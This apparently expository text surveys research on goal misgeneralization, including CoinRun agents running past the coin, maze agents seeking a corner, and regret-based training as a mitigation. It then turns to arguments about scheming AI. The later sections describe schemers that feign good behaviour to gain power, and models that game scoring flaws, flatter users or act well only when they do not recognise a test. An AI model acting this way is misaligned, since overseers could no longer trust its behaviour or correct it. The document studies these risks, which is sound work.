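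In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may be aiming at some goal, or it may be a "device" that maps its observations to actions by a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the path earns little reward and is more probable under the goal explanation. They tried the test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability that the agent had a goal was above 99.9 per cent for a path straight to where the goal used to be, and 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The test separates clear cases, but it soon requires too much computation in complex environments, so most claims about agents' goals are based on watching what the agents do.

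### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, the training program gives rewards instead of correct answers, and it strengthens actions that led to more reward than expected. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent this way in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent sees the pixels on the screen, starts at the left of a level, and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. The coin was at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, in all 100,000 training levels. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" therefore always agreed during training, just as colour and shape agree in the training pictures of the grid.

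The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. Agents trained with other random seeds behaved the same way.

Even an agent that couldn't see the coin would sometimes bump into it on the way. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss the coin, and their trained agents missed it less often. The coin may therefore have weakly attracted the agents, perhaps only when they were already close. The experiment shows that the agents relied mainly on the proxy, but not that they relied on it exclusively.

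When 2 per cent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, so that the proxy and the intended goal could conflict, agents ran past the coin much less often in the test. A larger share of such levels reduced this behaviour further.

### Why "go right" may be cheaper than "get the coin"

Both goals require the agent to avoid enemies and get over obstacles. Going for the coin also requires a coin detector and a way to turn the coin's position on the screen into a direction of travel, neither of which the agent needs to go right. Reward in training never depended on telling the coin from the end of the level, so a coin detector would not have increased it.

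Going right may also be easier to discover. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or are "denser", meaning they offer more frequent signs of progress. Every step to the right is progress towards the end of the level, while the coin gives a single reward when the level is over. An untrained agent that happens to move right more often will reach more coins, whether or not it can recognize one.

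After that, something like gradient starvation can set in. The training method scales each update by the difference between the agent's actual and expected reward. Once the agent collects the coin in almost every level and its expected reward reflects this, the difference is close to zero. Some pressure remains because a reward loses 0.1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, so reaching the coin 100 steps later reduces the reward by about 10 per cent. But this pressure favours speed, and running right is already a fast way to reach the coin.

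The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't separately measure how hard each goal is to learn, so it risks being circular, like calling colour simple because networks learn it.

### The actor and the critic

The agent's behaviour also fits another goal, reaching the tall wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues used their network's two outputs, which are built on shared layers. The "actor" chooses actions, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates determine which actions count as better than expected.

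The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then let the agent pass through the end wall. If the actor had headed for where the critic's estimates were highest, it would have stopped at the wall or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

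The actor had therefore learned something like "go right" and the critic something like "reach the wall". These two parts of one network trained on the same levels but learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. This kind of mismatch can't arise in an ordinary classifier, which has only one output. Even for one agent, the question of which goal training produced may not have a single answer.

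### Mazes, keys and chests

In another task, the agent is a mouse that has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. After training in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The walls differ from maze to maze, so a simple habit of movement like "go right" would not be enough to reach the corner. The agent still has to find a route, but it no longer has to locate the cheese.

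Langosco and colleagues also let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In the yellow-line mazes described earlier, their agent chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

The keys-and-chests task has no perfectly correlated proxy. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. With three keys and ten chests, every key is worth a reward, but with ten keys and three chests, seven of the keys are worthless. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it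 spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already owned, which the game displays in the corner of the screen.

### Which of these agents are hybrids

The clearest hybrid is the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so the corner was a close but imperfect proxy. An agent that just went to the corner would often have missed the cheese. A simple solution was probably to use both cues, heading for the corner region and then turning to the cheese once it was near.

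The network is one of 15 that Langosco's team trained, with regions from one to 15 squares on a side. The two networks with the smallest regions, including the one-square region where the correlation is perfect, didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right area at all. The team trained only one network for each region size, so chance may have played a part, but the pattern suggests that the hybrid arose because training gave the agent some reason to use the cheese.

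The network behaves like a switch but could still be computing a weighted sum. Suppose the corner has a constant pull of 2 and the cheese has a pull of 10 divided by its distance. The cheese's pull is then stronger when the cheese is less than five squares away, and the corner's is stronger when the cheese is farther away. The goal changes with the context, although no part of the network selects between goals.

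Mini and colleagues' experiments on the network's activations only partly fit a plain sum of two pulls. When they subtracted the change in activations caused by the presence of cheese, the network mostly ignored the cheese. Adding a similar change for the corner made the corner more attractive, and the two edits didn't interfere with each other when combined. This suggests two drives that researchers can adjust separately. But a plain sum would also predict that adding the cheese change makes the network seek cheese more often and that subtracting the corner change makes it seek the corner less, and neither happened.

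| Agent | Correlation in training | Behaviour when the goals conflict | Kind of mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | perfect | usually runs past the coin | almost pure proxy follower |
| Maze, cheese always in the corner | perfect | goes to the corner | none visible |
| Maze, cheese in a five-by-five area | close | cheese in some mazes, corner in others | switch, possibly a weighted sum inside |
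| Keys and chests | imperfect | collects useless keys, still opens chests | both count, with too much weight on keys |

Chance also affects which features an agent learns to rely on. When agents were trained to reach a yellow line, different runs came to rely on different colour channels. In these examples, the clear mixes of proxy and intended goal appear where the correlation between the two was imperfect.

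### How rare conflict cases can be before the proxy wins

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how often the proxy and the intended goal must conflict in training for an agent to learn the intended goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly and still do badly at the intended goal. They trained agents in three small grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and then tested them only on distinguishing levels.

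| Task | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels needed with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents did well on ordinary levels and pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones.

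Training can produce an agent that always pursues the proxy even if some levels distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. Suppose the return in each level (the total reward, with later rewards discounted) lies between 0 and 1. Such an agent loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. If 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, its average return is at most 0.01 below the best possible, so a training process that only gets within 0.01 of the best can end with this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they don't model inductive bias, so their theorem shows that training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy, not that it is likely to.

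Shares of 1 to 10 per cent are still surprisingly high. In the description-length calculation, a proxy 20 bits shorter than the goal lost its advantage after a handful of errors. The grid-world agents met new levels throughout training, so even at 1 per cent the proxy must have failed many times. One reason may be that a reward carries less information than a label. A classifier that gets a red square wrong is given the right answer by the label, but an agent that goes to an empty corner gets no reward and no indication of what would have earned one. It has to reach the cheese by chance before training can strengthen going there.

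Abdel Sadek and colleagues mainly propose training on regret, the gap between an agent's return in a level and the best possible return there. An agent that follows the proxy has low average regret but high regret on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A second program searches for high-regret levels and puts more of them into the training set. If the agent ignores the cheese, the training set fills up with levels where ignoring it lowers the return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its return on any mix of the available levels is within that margin of the best possible.

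In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The strongest method calculated the best possible return exactly, and it worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried. A version that estimated that return from the agent's own best attempts did worse than standard training in the keys-and-chests task, because agents seldom opened many chests by luck in levels with few of them.

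Agents trained near the threshold often switched between the proxy and the intended goal depending on where the cheese was. When the researchers placed the cheese at each of 122 positions in the same maze, these agents reached it at some positions but not others. They succeeded at more positions as the share of distinguishing levels rose or the training method improved.

If training contains no distinguishing levels, a program that only replays levels has none to amplify. One version that edits levels avoided this problem, but only when its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. All these methods also assume that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. Like tie training, they work by supplying information that the original training data lacked.

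### Simplicity arguments about advanced systems

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks which goals training would give a much more capable model that understands its own training. His "training saints" and schemers resemble Cotra's Saints and Schemers, except that his schemers specifically want power. A "reward-on-the-episode seeker" wants the reward itself. If scheming is a good strategy for gaining power, all three kinds of model could earn high reward.

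One argument for expecting schemers is that many possible goals could lead to scheming. Almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well in training, while a training saint must have one particular goal. Carlsmith gives this argument some weight, but he warns that counting candidates ignores the power of the selection process. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the candidates, then 100 extra steps would cancel the imbalance.

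A related argument is that training can find a simpler goal for a schemer than for a saint, because a schemer could have so many different goals. Carlsmith replies that the simpler goal doesn't save much. A schemer has to understand concepts such as honesty and reward anyway to perform well, so it could only save on connecting a concept to its motivation. He imagines this connection as a pointer to one entry in a list of concepts. If the list has 2⁵⁰ entries, the average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model.

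Whether 50 bits is a small amount depends on why simplicity matters. If a simpler goal helps because it frees parameters for other work, the reason Carlsmith finds most convincing, a saving of 50 parameters is negligible. If training instead favours short descriptions as the Occam argument assumes, 50 bits means odds of about 10¹⁵ to one. His comparison with the size of the model therefore rebuts only the first version of the argument. The second depends on a precise link between description length and probability in large models, which nobody has yet measured.

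Another of Carlsmith's objections applies to both versions. If training strongly favored the simplest long-term goal, and the path of training didn't matter, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because that happened to be simple to specify. He finds this implausible. The game-playing agents offer some support, since they always learned to pursue something prominent in training, such as a corner or a set of keys. But they were small networks trained on little else, so they had few other goals available.

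Carlsmith thinks schemers can probably have simpler goals, but that the advantage may be very small. He expects the extra reasoning that scheming requires to outweigh it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed, somewhat better-than-human model trained by the standard methods of 2023, and he based that estimate mostly on other arguments.

### Several motives at once

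The simplicity argument is easiest to state if a model has one goal in one place, separate from the abilities it uses to pursue that goal. Carlsmith also considers models whose motivation is a "tangled kludge" of habits, impulses and patterns of attention. Turning such a model into a schemer would mean redirecting all of these, and he thinks this makes it harder for training to produce one.

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alexander Turner proposed in 2022, treats that kind of motivation as the normal result of training. In this view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, in the situations where they did so, and the model does not necessarily come to want reward itself. Repeated rewards build up many drives, or "shards", each active in certain contexts, and behaviour comes from their combined influence.

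The maze network that Turner's team studied looks much like this. Nearby cheese attracts it, and otherwise it tends towards the corner. The networks from the same series that ignored distant cheese are also consistent with shard theory, because if an agent reached the cheese without using a cheese detector, reward had no cheese-related computation to strengthen. The theory is therefore compatible with both hybrids and exclusive reliance on the proxy, and predicting which will occur requires knowing what the network computed early in training.

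The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out in December 2025, starts from the selection process. It asks which "cognitive patterns", the internal processes that drive a model's behaviour, cause actions that make training keep them. It gives three main answers:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or want influence over the model's behaviour after training, for its own sake.
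- Schemers want that influence as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges have a set of narrower motives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour, such as writing code that passes a particular test and telling users what they want to hear.

At their best, all three behave identically in training, including when they exploit flaws in the scoring. Selection can't favour one over another, so the outcome depends on priors, meaning how readily training produces each pattern apart from the reward it earns. These priors play the same role as inductive bias in the colour-and-shape grid.

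A kludge of narrow motives is a hybrid, but it differs from a mix of colour and shape. In the grid, either feature is enough on its own, so the second adds nothing. In varied training, each narrow motive covers only some of the tasks, so a model needs several, such as passing tests when it writes code and flattering the user in conversation. Similarly, the network that read both digits and patterns used two imperfect modules. The alternative is one broad motive, such as wanting reward, plus the reasoning to work out what earns it in each case. The Occam argument doesn't settle which of these has the shorter description, and the classifier experiments don't test this.

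### What carries over to language models

Training also doesn't distinguish between perfectly matched goals in larger systems, because this indifference doesn't depend on how the system works. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), a theoretical paper about getting AI systems to answer questions truthfully, includes a general result that training may lead to goal misgeneralization if the training environment is ambiguous between two goals. Like the theorem on distinguishing levels, this result establishes a possibility without estimating its probability.

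It is less certain that one cue will also dominate in agents built from language models. The game-playing agents started with random weights and had to learn every feature detector from pixels. A language model already represents many possible goals before anyone trains it to act, and classifiers were most likely to rely on a mix of cues when they already represented those cues before training. Developers can also state the intended goal in an instruction to a language model, which they could not do for an agent whose only input was an image of a maze.

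The correlation also has a different cause when the model is a schemer. In CoinRun, the coin and the end of the level coincided because of how the researchers built the levels, so moving the coin was enough to separate the two goals. A schemer's long-term goal coincides with good behaviour because the schemer has worked out that behaving well serves that goal. A test that puts the two in conflict then works only if the model doesn't recognize it as a test, or if it expects to gain more by acting on its goal immediately than by waiting.

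Recent experiments with language models fill only part of this gap. The hotel experiment and the comparison of 37 text features concern habits and preferences within a single response, not objectives that a model pursues over many steps.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralization. It also describes a different failure, in which feedback on language models' answers made the models better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making the answers more accurate. In that case the feedback favoured the proxy over the intended goal, so inductive bias isn't needed to explain the result.

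As with the agent that ran to the end of the level, several explanations could fit a language model that exploits flaws in its scoring. The model might want reward, want to appear successful, be scheming, or be following a kludge of learned habits. These possibilities lead to different behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to obtain reward as they became available, while a model following a kludge of habits tuned to its training tasks would be less likely to find and pursue a strategy unlike any it had practised.

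The behavioral selection model also leaves out changes that happen after selection, as its proponents acknowledge. An AI that reflects on its motives might revise them, and AIs that share memories or messages might pass motives on to one another. The CoinRun agent could do neither, so its goal during the test was whatever goal it had at the end of training.
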